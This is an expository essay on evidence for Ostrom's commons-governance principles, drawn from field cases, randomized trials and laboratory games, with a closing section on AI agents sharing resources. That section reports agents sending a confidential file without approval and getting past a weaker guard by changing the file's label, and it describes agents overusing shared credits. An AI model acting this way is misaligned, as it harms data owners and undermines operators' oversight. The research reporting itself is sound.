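Communities that follow one principle tend to follow others, so the table cannot show which principles contribute to success. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, looked at combinations instead. They recoded 69 of the 77 cases, with three coders on each, and used a stricter definition of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no problems with conflict or trust. Thirty-nine cases met it. The successful cases had 8.7 of the 11 principles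 on average and the others had 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30 per cent of irrigation systems, 20 per cent of forests and none of the fisheries succeeded.

The team then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that treats each case as a row of yes-or-no answers and searches for the smallest sets of answers associated with success. Only 27 cases had the complete rows it requires. Four combinations were associated with success. Most of them included resource boundaries, proportional contributions, accountable monitors and conflict resolution, and each added five or six more principles. A successful community therefore typically had nine or ten of the 11. Some successful irrigation systems and forests lacked either nested enterprises or collective choice, so neither is strictly necessary. The successful fisheries with complete data had all 11.

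These combinations are fragile, because eleven yes-or-no answers can form 2,048 rows and 27 cases can fill at most 27 of them. The results changed when the team filled the gaps in the other 42 cases, first with all "no" and then with all "yes". The team warns against treating any of the combinations as general. The result for fisheries is the weakest, since 13 of the 20 fishery cases had no usable information on whether monitors were accountable to the users.

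The two parts of principle 2, rules that suit local conditions and contributions in proportion to benefits, had the strongest support. Both were common in successes and rare in failures, whatever the resource. Graduated sanctions came next, although their support was among the weaker in the earlier review.

Baggio and colleagues also suspect that the resource affects which of the other principles matter most. An irrigator at the end of a canal can look upstream to see why no water is arriving. Tuna boats on the open sea are much harder to watch, so tuna fishers depend more on controlling who may fish. This is plausible, but the team compared whole sectors, and their fisheries category includes oysters, which stay in place, as well as tuna.

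### Which way the cause runs

Even a perfect association would not show that the principles cause success. Two studies of forest guards in India show why. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in the Kumaon Himalaya were in better condition where villages had hired guards for more months of the year. Agrawal and Chhatre later examined 95 community-managed forests and found that those with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards, and fining people more often, when a forest is already in trouble.

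Some other feature of a community could also explain both why it follows the principles and why it succeeds. Singleton and Taylor argued that each of Ostrom's successful cases was a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this is why its members could set up and maintain such institutions. Harkes, who studied traditional fisheries in Indonesia, thought that trust, legitimacy and transparency were the real "glue". If they are right, copying the rules into a place without that kind of community would achieve little.

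Researchers can test this by randomly choosing which communities get a new institution, so that the communities' own characteristics don't determine which ones get it. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) did this for monitoring in six countries, introducing it in 400 communities and comparing them with 347 others (*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*).

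| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with monitoring | Communities without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water in cities | Pollution | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought and overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Cutting by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
| Uganda | Forest | Cutting by residents | 60 | 50 |

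Local organisers trained residents as monitors and paid them to report on the resource every month or quarter, for 12 to 15 months. Residents then heard the results at meetings or read them on fliers. According to Bhumi Purohit's policy brief of the same title, at least 80 per cent of the communities in five of the countries monitored in every quarter. The exception was Brazil, where the organisers were less present in the communities and the water sensors did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were also less likely to start monitoring if their leaders or residents had trouble coordinating.

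Across the six countries, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and made users slightly better informed and more satisfied. These effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on people's willingness to protect the resource themselves, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

The trials provide much better evidence of cause than the case studies. They also partly answer Singleton and Taylor's objection, since outsiders started the monitoring in communities that had not asked for it. But outsiders also paid for it, and the trials were too short to show whether anyone would continue monitoring without the money.

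### The forest next door

The Ugandan trial was close to an ideal test of a single principle, monitoring. Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink (2021), in *Can community monitoring save the commons?*, chose 110 villages that already met most of the other principles at least in part. The villages had clear boundaries, graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes, and organisations of forest users negotiated the rules with the national forest authority. But they lacked monitoring by people who answered to the village. Outsiders did most of the patrolling, and 46 per cent of the villagers surveyed agreed that they found it hard to judge the size of their own forest.

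In each village with the programme, six residents walked set paths through the forest every month, recorded cut trees and other damage, and presented the results at a meeting using a poster. At the end, 74 per cent of households in these villages said that somebody had measured the forest, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere, so the monitoring clearly took place. But overall forest use did not detectably change. The estimated effect was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much villages normally differ.

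A possible explanation is that at least some villagers moved their cutting to places where nobody would catch them, as Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively conclude from satellite images. In the monitored areas, the programme seems to have saved about 450 square metres of forest per village, although that estimate is statistically uncertain. In nearby areas with little or no monitoring, villages with the programme lost about 12,600 square metres more forest than villages without it, so a researcher who measured only the monitored areas might have reported a success.

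A trial in Namibia tested a larger package of measures. *Community-based rangeland management in Namibia improves resource governance* (Coppock, Crowley and colleagues, 2022) reports on a four-year programme that helped cattle owners combine their herds, rotate them according to a plan and set up committees to oversee it. The organisers also built water points and gave training. A random draw assigned 19 areas to the programme and left another 19 without it.

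Many herders adopted the new institutions. By the end of the programme, the share who planned grazing together was 28 percentage points higher than in the other areas, where it was 22 per cent. An index of collective action was 1.53 standard deviations higher, and two years later it was still 0.89 higher. The pasture did not benefit, and may have got worse. Two years after the programme ended, wet-season sites in its areas had about 121 kilograms less fresh plant matter per hectare than sites elsewhere, which had 459 kilograms, though this difference was only weakly significant. The cattle were no healthier or more productive, and the households were no better off.

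Outsiders are part of the explanation. In the programme areas, 23 per cent of herd owners reported uninvited herds on their land in the previous year, against 16 per cent elsewhere. The grass these communities had saved for the dry season and their new water points made their land more attractive, and they could not keep other people's cattle out. Coppock and colleagues think that the dry, degraded land may recover slowly or hardly respond to better grazing, so the trial does not prove that firmer boundaries would have been enough.

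Other evaluations of community resource programmes are few and mostly weak. *Citizen engagement in public services in low‐ and middle‐income countries*, a systematic review, reports a pooled gain in income or spending of 0.08 standard deviations from three studies. It rates most of the research on such programmes as at risk of bias.

### What the list leaves out

Agrawal, who studied the forest guards, also objected that Ostrom presented the principles as general features of success, when the effect of each may depend on other conditions. Researchers have proposed many such conditions, including group size, differences among members, dependence on the resource and access to markets. Bardhan studied 48 irrigation communities in south India and found less cooperation in those with closer links to towns and markets. In Papua New Guinea, fishing communities near markets had probably overfished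 the more valuable species. The road and the ice factory at Mawelle had a similar effect.

Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete, but reply that the principles are still associated with success, and they treat that association as probabilistic. The reply is fair, but field researchers will never have enough cases to work out how all the conditions interact, because adding four more yes-or-no conditions to the 11 principles raises the number of possible combinations from 2,048 to 32,768.

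Critics such as Frances Cleaver think the principles don't account enough for power. A village may hold open meetings that its richest families control, or officials may create a committee that exists mainly on paper. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to an assembly that was supposed to manage the grazing land but was ineffective. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated sanctions in their rules, but only the one that managed its forest well applied them strictly.

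Defenders can answer that the principles concern rules in use, so a meeting that the elite controls does not count as collective choice. Some of the critics whom Cox and colleagues reviewed do not argue that the principle does harm when a community actually follows it. But if defenders can say after any failure that the principle was present only on paper, no failure can count against it. Researchers can avoid this problem only by recording how the rules work before they know how the resource has fared.

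Inequality is harder to deal with because it affects what counts as success. Under the definition in the 2010 review, a forest that recovered after its poorest users lost their firewood would count as a success. Baggio's team used a stricter definition that rules out open conflict and distrust, but people who have lost access may be too weak to cause a conflict that an outside researcher would notice.

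Boundaries raise the same worry, since they always exclude someone. Turner, who worked on herding in West Africa, objected that development workers expect a fixed community with a fixed territory. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, groups of herders instead share overlapping zones and renegotiate access as the need arises. Turner did not want open access, however. A boundary can therefore work without a line on a map if users agree on how to decide who gets in.

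Cleaver also questioned the need for sanctions. In the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, she found that people preferred to spend their time reaching consensus about water, and that the village that seemed to cooperate best on water also had many other shared activities, such as savings clubs and church groups. This supports the view that strong social ties can partly replace penalties, but it offers little help to a group whose members lack such ties.

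### From villages to the planet

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small groups. Oran Young and Fikret Berkes doubted that lessons from villages would apply to large systems, where people are strangers and decisions in one country affect resources in another. Cox and colleagues had no large-scale cases to answer them with, but thought proportional costs, participation, conflict resolution and nested layers could plausibly help at higher levels too. They agreed that communities probably cannot solve large environmental problems alone.

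Eduardo Araral, a scholar of public policy, has defended Hardin by arguing that Ostrom's criticism holds for small, locally governed resources, while Hardin seems to be right about large national, regional and global ones. It is hard to deny that this describes what has happened to the open ocean and the atmosphere, but it is a weaker argument for Hardin's remedies. Those remedies, taxes and enforceable property rights, need an authority that can impose them, and none exists for the whole planet. Governments that want one have to agree on it first, which brings back the problem of who will do the work of making rules.

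Ostrom warned against panaceas, or single solutions that people apply everywhere. By 2007 she was calling for "diagnostic methods" to identify which combinations of conditions shape people's choices in a particular place. Cox's team complained in their 2009 draft that some scholars mistook the principles for blueprints. A government that imposed one standard version of them on every village would break the principle that rules should fit local conditions, much as the municipality did in Dhulikhel.

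### What a designer can infer

The success rates in the 2010 table may be too high for institutions designed for new settings, because about half of the table's cases succeeded and new attempts may do much worse. Suppose that only 20 of 100 new groups will succeed. If clear user boundaries are as common among successes and failures as they were in the review, 19 of the 20 successes will have them, and so will 21 of the 80 failures. Just under half of the 40 groups with clear boundaries will therefore succeed, compared with 79 per cent in the table. Only one of the 60 groups without them will succeed, so a missing principle predicts failure more reliably than a present one predicts success.

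A missing principle shows the designer where to look, but supplying it may not be enough. When Ugandan villages gained the monitoring they had lacked, tree cutting appears to have moved to nearby areas. Before adding monitors or limits, a designer should find out where else the users could go and who else could come in.

The designer should also measure the resource directly. In Namibia, the plans, meetings and shared herds looked like progress, and only weighing the cattle and sampling the grass showed that the land had not improved.

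## What do laboratory experiments show about talk, punishment and self-made rules?

The Namibian programme gave herders grazing plans, committees, water points and training at once, so researchers cannot tell from its results what effect each had. Ordinary field cases have the same problem, because communities that hold frequent meetings also tend to watch one another and punish cheats. In a laboratory, researchers can start with a group with no institution, add one feature and measure how much the group's earnings change.

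In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran laboratory experiments on common-pool resources to test promises alone, punishment alone, and promises backed by punishment. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words".

### Eight players and a shared investment

Eight people sat at computer terminals and made the same decision over many rounds. Each received either 10 or 25 tokens per round, depending on the experiment, and divided them between two investments. A token in the outside investment always earned 5 cents, much as an hour of factory work earns a fixed wage. The other investment was the common-pool resource, and each token in it earned less as the group put in more. If X is the group's total, each token earned

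23 − X/4 cents.

A group earned the most when its players put in 36 tokens in total. The results below give each group's gain over the outside investment as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Tokens in the common resource | Cents per token | Group's gain over the outside investment | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 14 | 324 cents | 100% |
| 64 | 7 | 128 cents | 39.5% |
| 72 | 5 | 0 cents | 0% |
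| 80 | 3 | −160 cents | −49% |

The players had the same temptation as Hardin's herdsmen. Suppose four of them put in four tokens each and four put in five each, for a total of 36. A player who goes from four tokens to five gains 7.75 cents, while the other seven together lose 8 cents. The temptation lasts until all eight have put in eight tokens each, a total of 64. At that point, anyone who adds a token or takes one out loses a quarter of a cent. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice.

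Standard theory predicts a total of 64 tokens in every round. Nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, because there is no later cooperation to protect. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before it either, and so on back to the first round. The theory predicts the same total if the players can talk, since nothing enforces their promises. It also predicts the same total if they can fine one another, since the player who imposes a fine has to pay for it and the benefit goes to everyone else.

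### What the groups earned

When players could not talk or punish, the theory predicted their average earnings roughly correctly. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom (2002) reports that groups earned an average of 34 per cent of the maximum when each player had 10 tokens, but only 21 per cent when each had 25, although the equilibrium is the same for both. Having more tokens made bigger mistakes possible. Eight players with 10 tokens each can put at most 80 into the shared resource, but with 25 each they can put in 200, and each token then loses 27 cents.

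Individual players rarely put in the eight tokens the theory predicted. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes a pulsing pattern. Players put in more after a round in which the resource had paid over 5 cents a token, which drove the return down, and then they cut back until it recovered. Peter Deadman programmed simple software agents with similar rules of thumb and got the same pulses.

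The researchers then changed the rules for groups whose members had 25 tokens each, where the temptation to overuse the resource was greatest. These are the averages in Ostrom's 2002 summary.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
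| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote for their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

The 1998 paper gives lower averages for two of these conditions, −3 per cent with neither talk nor fines and 62 per cent with repeated talk. Both sets of figures show that talk helped a great deal, but they lead to different answers on whether talking before every round did better, after costs, than talking once and then using fines.

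### Why talk worked

The players left their terminals, sat facing one another and usually began by working out which total would earn the group the most. They then agreed on how much each person should put in, went back to their terminals and decided in private. They could see the group's total after each round but not who had broken the agreement.

Most players kept their agreements. Groups with 10 tokens each reached 99 per cent of the maximum return when they could talk before every round, and players put more into the shared resource than they had agreed to on only 19 of 368 occasions. Players with 25 tokens each broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time if they talked before every round and 25 per cent if they talked only once. Ostrom compares the players with 10 tokens to farmers cutting trees with handsaws, and those with 25 to farmers with chain saws, who can take much more before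 anyone reacts.

In 1995, Moir tested whether talk helps only because it lets players work out which joint strategy earns the most. Players who were told the strategy used the resource less in the next round, then went back to their earlier behavior. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found much the same in a public-goods experiment, in which players contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group. Knowing the best joint strategy is therefore not enough if a player has no reason to think the others will stick to it.

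Repeated talk also gave players a kind of penalty they could impose at almost no expense: they could scold whoever had cheated, even without knowing who it was. One player complained, "Some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon." Ostrom reports that such remarks often brought cheats back into line.

Talk was free in these experiments, but villagers have to give up time for meetings. In another version, the players could talk only if enough of them paid for it, so each had a reason to let the others pay. These groups still averaged about 80 per cent of the maximum, compared with 34 per cent without talk. This is some evidence that people will make the effort to organise themselves, at least when the cost is small and the benefit is obvious.

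### Why fines alone did little

In the experiments with fines, the screen showed what each numbered player had put in. After ten rounds, the players learned that they could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. They often did, although theory predicted that they never would. Elster was right that punishing a cheat is a burden, but many people accept it. Players used fines more when the fee was low and when each cent of the fee bought a larger fine.

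Most of the fines went to people who had invested heavily in the shared resource, and overuse fell. The group's yield rose from 21 to 37 per cent of the maximum, but fees and fines used up 28 percentage points, leaving the group worse off than it would have been without them. Players who had been fined sometimes fined those who had invested the least, because they suspected them of having imposed the earlier fines. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge".

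The experiments exaggerated one of these costs, the fine itself. If a player paid 20 cents to fine someone 40, the experimenters took 60 cents out of the group's earnings. In a village, the fine usually goes to someone else who lives there. In Törbel the official kept half, and in Hirano the money went to the school. The effort of catching and confronting a cheat is a loss in both settings, but a village as a whole loses little from the fine.

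Monitoring, however, was easier in the laboratory than in a village. The players saw what everyone had put in, without errors or effort, while a Japanese village had to pay detectives to find out who was in the forest. Game theory suggests that the burden of monitoring matters. Ostrom and Franz Weissing built a model of irrigation in which water theft stays low only if the reward for finding a thief makes up for the effort of monitoring.

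Six further groups of experienced players could talk and then decide whether to have fines, how large to make them and how much each person should put in. Four of the groups adopted fines, of between 10 cents and a dollar. They earned 93 per cent of the maximum and lost only 3 percentage points to fees and fines, because players broke the agreement just 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that decided against fines earned 56 per cent, and their players broke agreements 42 per cent of the time.

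This is weaker support for self-made rules than it looks, because the groups themselves chose whether to adopt fines. Players who trust one another may find it easier to agree on fines and may also be less likely to cheat, whatever the fines. Comparing only four groups with two cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the people.

### A resource that moves and regrows

The resource in these games was reset at the start of every round, however the players had treated it. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game with a resource that players could destroy. Five players moved figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a screen and collected tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid started with 210 tokens, and new ones grew at a rate that depended on how many were left. A group could collect about 665 tokens in four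 minutes by keeping half the grid full until near the end.

The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups, and each group played six periods of four minutes. In three periods, the players could send text messages beforehand, punish one another, or do both. In the other three they could do neither. Punishing meant giving up one token to take two from somebody else. About half the groups had these options in the first three periods, and the rest had them in the last three.

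Groups that could neither talk nor punish at the start emptied the grid in about 90 seconds and then had nothing left to collect. Those that could talk often agreed not to collect anything for a while so that the tokens could spread. Talking raised a group's harvest by about 92 tokens, from a little under 300, and by about 17 more for each period in which the group could talk. Groups that had talked during the first three periods still collected about 121 more tokens in later periods than groups that had not, even after they could no longer talk.

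Letting players punish each other had almost no effect on the harvest, whether or not they could also talk. Players who were punished slowed down if the group could talk, but otherwise went on behaving like everyone else. Without talk, they may not have known whether they had annoyed somebody by taking too much, moving too fast or collecting in the wrong place. A penalty changes behaviour more easily when the person punished knows which rule it is for.

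Punishment may also have damaged groups' agreements. After talk ended, harvests held up in groups that had only talked but fell in groups that had been able to both talk and punish. Janssen and colleagues found this fall only in groups that had actually used punishment. This last comparison is weaker than the others because groups chose whether to punish, and those that did may already have had more trouble.

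*Covenants with and without a Sword* and the grid experiment therefore agree about the effect of talk but differ on whether adding fines helps. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* supports the grid experiment's result on fines. It found that individual punishment did not raise cooperation or the yield of the resource, with or without informal agreements, while the agreements themselves worked significantly better. Earlier studies had found that punishment raises cooperation in public-goods games, but in those games every token contributed brings the same return. In this experiment, as in a fishery, the return depends on how much effort everyone puts in.

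### Who does the punishing

Individual punishment fails worst when people punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter reported such punishment in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), a study of public-goods games with students in 16 cities. It was rare in some cities, but in others players often fined people who had contributed more than they had, and punishment did little to increase cooperation there. Revenge may have been one motive, since high contributors were the most likely to have fined low contributors.

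Revenge can also start a feud. In the grid experiment, punished players hit back 9 per cent of the time when the group could talk and 13 per cent when it could not. Players who could not talk said fear of retaliation was an important reason for not punishing anyone. In one public-goods experiment, people who had five chances per round to punish and hit back ended up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

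The villages Ostrom studied mostly worked differently. A guard in Valencia or a detective in Japan acted for the whole community, applied a rule that everyone knew and imposed a set penalty. An offender who wanted revenge would have had to confront the whole village, and one who thought the guard was wrong could complain to a court or a headman. The drawback is that a village has to pay its guard even in a year without thefts, whereas individuals who punish cheats pay only when somebody cheats.

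Individuals can get some of the same advantages if they act together. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, note that people in small societies usually gossip first and punish only when most of the group thinks it legitimate. In their mathematical model, people signal that they are willing to punish and go ahead only if enough others are willing too. The punishers' total loss from punishing a free-rider falls as more people join in. In the model, punishment can then spread even if few people are willing to punish at first, and it raises the group's average payoff.

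People do not necessarily need a guard if they agree on what counts as an offence. *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation* (2017) reports an experiment in which players could move between groups with different systems of punishment and could agree on how people ought to behave. Punishment by individuals quickly became efficient, and the players seldom had to use it. The four groups that had voted for their own fines also support this, since individual players still did the fining. These groups were all small, however, and a town with thousands of irrigators would find it harder to reach such a consensus without officials.

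### Does it matter that people chose the rule?

Cooperative groups may choose different rules from other groups, which makes it hard to tell whether choosing a rule makes it work better. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman addressed this problem in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and voted on whether to add a penalty for defecting against a partner who cooperated. The computer then randomly decided whether to follow the vote or make the choice itself.

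Some groups got the penalty because they had voted for it, and others got the same penalty from the computer. Among people who had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs, cooperation rose more when the penalty came from the vote. The extra increase could not have come from the penalty itself or from the kind of people who wanted it.

The effect could still have come from what the vote revealed, because a player who learns that most of the group voted for a penalty can infer that most of them probably want to cooperate. Another experiment, in which a third party imposed the fines, was designed to rule out this explanation too. Players still responded more strongly to punishment when they had chosen the system by majority vote, so the third party could get the same cooperation with milder penalties. This may partly explain why fines of a few pennies were enough in Castellón, where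 the irrigators had made the rules themselves.

### Do penalties have to start small?

None of the experiments above tested whether penalties should grow with repeated offences. A test would need to compare a graduated scale with a flat one, preferably with similar overall severity. If the graduated fines were lower for everybody, a better result might show only that the flat fines had been too high. Suppose a flat rule sets a fine of 3 tons of fish for every offence, while a graduated rule sets 1 ton for the first, 2 for the second and so on. Someone who cheats five times loses 15 tons under either rule, but someone who cheats once loses 3 tons under the flat rule and only 1 under the graduated one.

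van Klingeren and Buskens (2023), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, compared graduated penalties with strict ones in a common-pool resource game. In some groups the players chose the type of penalty, and in others the experimenters did. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term. The results gave only partial support to the idea that penalties work better when players choose them, which is weaker than what the voting experiments found.

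A long-term advantage for graduated sanctions fits Ostrom's explanation that a mild first penalty keeps a basically willing person in the system, because the resentment a harsh one causes would take time to show. But graduated sanctions were among the less well-supported principles in the 2010 review of field cases. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues also found that graduated sanctions mattered less in historical European commons than Ostrom had suggested. Commoners used them mainly against immediate threats to the resource. Those who could govern themselves used fewer sanctions of any kind.

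Some causal evidence therefore supports graduated penalties, but not enough to show how much they help or how steeply they should rise. A designer has better reason to make sure people understand and accept a rule than to get the scale of fines exactly right.

### Which principles have been put to the test

Collective choice has the best experimental support of Ostrom's principles. Random assignment separated the effect of voting on a rule from the effect of the rule itself, and the large benefits of talk suggest why collective choice might help. The experiments support sanctions mainly as a backup to an agreement. The best causal evidence for monitoring is still the modest effect in the six-country field trials, because players in the laboratory games usually received their information without having to gather it.

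The evidence on conflict resolution is indirect. Players who could talk were able to clear up what a penalty was for, but none of these games had anything like Valencia's water court. The case for the other principles rests on field correlations, because the experimenters fixed most of the relevant conditions in advance: nobody could join the group, everyone had the same number of tokens, and no government could overturn what the players decided. The principles left untested in the lab include fit with local conditions and contributions in proportion to benefits, which had the strongest support when Baggio's team compared successful and failed communities.

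## Are rules about single acts enough for AI agents that share a resource?

The laboratory groups that did best usually worked out how much the whole group should take and then agreed on each player's share. Developers of AI agents mostly start with the single agent. They rely on per-act rules, which permit or forbid each act regardless of what all the acts add up to.

Rules about single acts take several forms. Permissions determine which tools and files an agent can reach. Training teaches a model to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, adds instructions for the job. A guard, a separate piece of software, can check each action and block it before it takes effect.

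Rules about single acts can work very well when an act is wrong whoever does it. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave agents a job involving a confidential file. A specialist at another organisation could do the job better, but the file was not supposed to go there without approval. With no rule in place, agents sent it without approval in 46 of 384 trials. Detailed instructions reduced this to zero, as did a guard that checked each action against the file's original permissions. The guard blocked attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the job properly. A weaker guard that relied on the file's current label, which agents could change, let 22 violations through.

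The better guard needed only the information in the file's own record. The harm from a catch of fish, however, depends on how many fish are left and who else is fishing.

### A sixth user who obeys the rule

Suppose the lake's five users have a rule that nobody may take more than 10 tons a round. A sixth user arrives, and each of the six takes 10 tons. Together they take 60 tons a round, as much as five users taking 12 each, so they empty the lake in the third round. An inspector who checked each catch separately would find nothing wrong, because nobody has broken the rule.

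A bad season can do the same damage without a newcomer. If disease cuts the stock to 80 tons and the original five keep taking 10 each, they also empty the lake in the third round.

Because the remaining fish double, the users can take half the stock between them without shrinking it. If the lake holds S tons and has N users, the safe cap for each user is

S / (2N) tons.

| Users | Tons in the lake | Safe cap per user | Result of a fixed 10-ton cap |
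|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 tons | The lake lasts |
| 6 | 100 | 8.3 tons | Empty in the third round |
| 5 | 80 | 8 tons | Empty in the third round |
| 10 | 100 | 5 tons | Empty in the first round |

A designer could replace the number 10 in the rule with this formula. But then somebody would have to count the users and measure the fish every round, and the users would have to trust the result. The rule would depend on monitoring and on a decision about who counts as a user, so it would no longer be a per-act rule. Mawelle's fishers had the same problem, because their sequence set each net's turn but did not limit the number of nets.

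### What agents already share

In the best-documented case so far, the shared resource is the time of people who maintain free software. Anyone can send them a report of a security flaw, and an hour spent on one report can't be spent on another. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, have published figures for several years.

In 2025, fewer than 5 per cent of the reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability, down from over 15 per cent in earlier years. Many were "slop", worthless text that people had generated with AI. The project banned people who sent slop, and in January 2026 it stopped paying rewards. Such a ban is a rule about single acts, and it suited the problem because a made-up report wastes time no matter how many others arrive.

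The reports then improved. By April, almost every report involved AI, most were of very high quality, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 per cent, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, heard the same from maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, though his poll was informal.

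In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day. He was spending almost all his working time on them and worried about his colleagues' health. Banning bad reports could do little to reduce the workload, since most reports were now worth reading. These reports also made curl safer, so the sensible number was well above zero, but no reporter could tell from his own report whether the team had time for it.

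Some projects have had it worse. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) quotes Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, who estimates that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, while some now get hundreds at once. Each takes two to eight hours, so a hundred would take one person at least five full working weeks. Robinson thinks more people are having agents find and report flaws automatically, but maintainers usually cannot tell an agent's report from one by a person using an AI tool.

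Websites face similar pressure on their servers. The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images and video from Wikimedia, Wikipedia's publisher, had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024. The main cause was scraper bots, programs that copy web pages in bulk for AI companies. Bots make up 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. Most scrapers are simpler than AI agents, but they show the strain many programs put on a free service when none of their owners pays for the load.

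Computing capacity and energy are likely to be the next resources that AI agents share. An operator may run dozens of agents on one cluster of machines, and agents that trade electricity for different companies could draw on the same reservoir or power line.

In all these cases agents or other programs use the resource. But writers on an "AI commons" often mean data, models or computers that people own and run together. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Ostrom's principles to classify such arrangements, from data cooperatives to publicly funded supercomputers. Wikipedia is an example of both kinds of commons. A million programs can read an article without using it up, but they do use up server capacity and the time of the staff who maintain the servers.

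### Why restraint may lose out

In August 2026, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, examined shared resources in a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). In its first example, a team of agents shares a fixed daily pool of API credits, which pay for calls to an outside software service. Each agent does its own job better by calling the service whenever that helps, but together they use up the credits well before the pool refills. Every agent then has to stop, including those that used little. The damage lasts only until the next day, so the credits are more like radio bandwidth than like fish. Overuse in the second example, the reservoir or power line, could do lasting harm. Neither example describes a recorded incident.

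People make the same mistake, but Reid and colleagues think language-model agents are especially prone to it. An employee might guess that he should leave some credits for his coworkers, but an agent may overlook this unless its instructions include it. Even an agent with such instructions may weigh its current task against future supply differently than its operator intended.

Reid and colleagues also reject voluntary restraint as a solution. If one organisation tells its agents to hold back, other organisations' agents will take more, and repeated competition favours whichever agents take the most. They cite earlier work suggesting that an agent that sees others overusing a resource may start taking more itself. Hardin made the same argument about appeals to conscience. The argument is convincing for an agent that holds back whatever the others do, but weaker where users can see one another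 complying, as they could in Valencia. Reid and colleagues also accept that monitoring, quotas and graduated sanctions can sustain a commons.

Its remedies therefore have to come from the framework that all the organisations share. Only some of them respond to the total.

| Control in the report | How it works | Does it respond to total use? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory limits or goals | Every organisation must limit its agents' use or give them a sustainability goal | Only if somebody sets the limits with the total in mind |
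| Joint testing | The organisations run their agents together in a simulation | Yes, before deployment |
| Pricing, quotas or rationing | Agents can get the resource only through a system that charges or limits them | Yes, if the operator adjusts the price or quota to demand |
| Circuit breakers | The system slows agents down and finally pauses them as total use passes set thresholds | Yes, while the agents are running |

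Reid and colleagues want the thresholds for circuit breakers to be secret, so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy makes sense against an agent that would otherwise stop just short of every limit, but Ostrom's cases and the grid experiment suggest that it also makes it harder for users to correct their behaviour or object to a bad limit. The list also contains no procedure for changing a limit that turns out to be wrong.

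Where no common framework exists, an organisation can still cap its own agents' actions and consumption. This protects the organisation from a runaway bill, but others can still overuse the resource.

### Testing the model together with its rules

Safety tests of one model at a time will miss harm that depends on the group. For example, a model that takes 10 tons from a lake can pass a safety test when there are four other users and still help to empty the lake when there are five. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues make this argument in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They call shared codebases, databases and computing power "artificial commons" and want researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution", a group of models together with the rules and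 enforcement they work under.

A tester would run the same models through repeated dilemmas and change one part of the arrangement at a time. The paper suggests varying the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement method and how a group can recover after a breach, as well as the model and the task. In the lake example, a tester could add a sixth agent, halve the stock or replace fines with a temporary ban, and then measure how many fish remain.

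The paper focuses on sanctions but does not recommend more of them. It holds that a penalty is useful only if the offender can understand it, the group accepts it as legitimate, it is proportionate, and someone can reverse it. The laboratory experiments with people support this view, since fines without communication led to confusion and revenge. The paper proposes a research programme on AI agents but reports no results about them.

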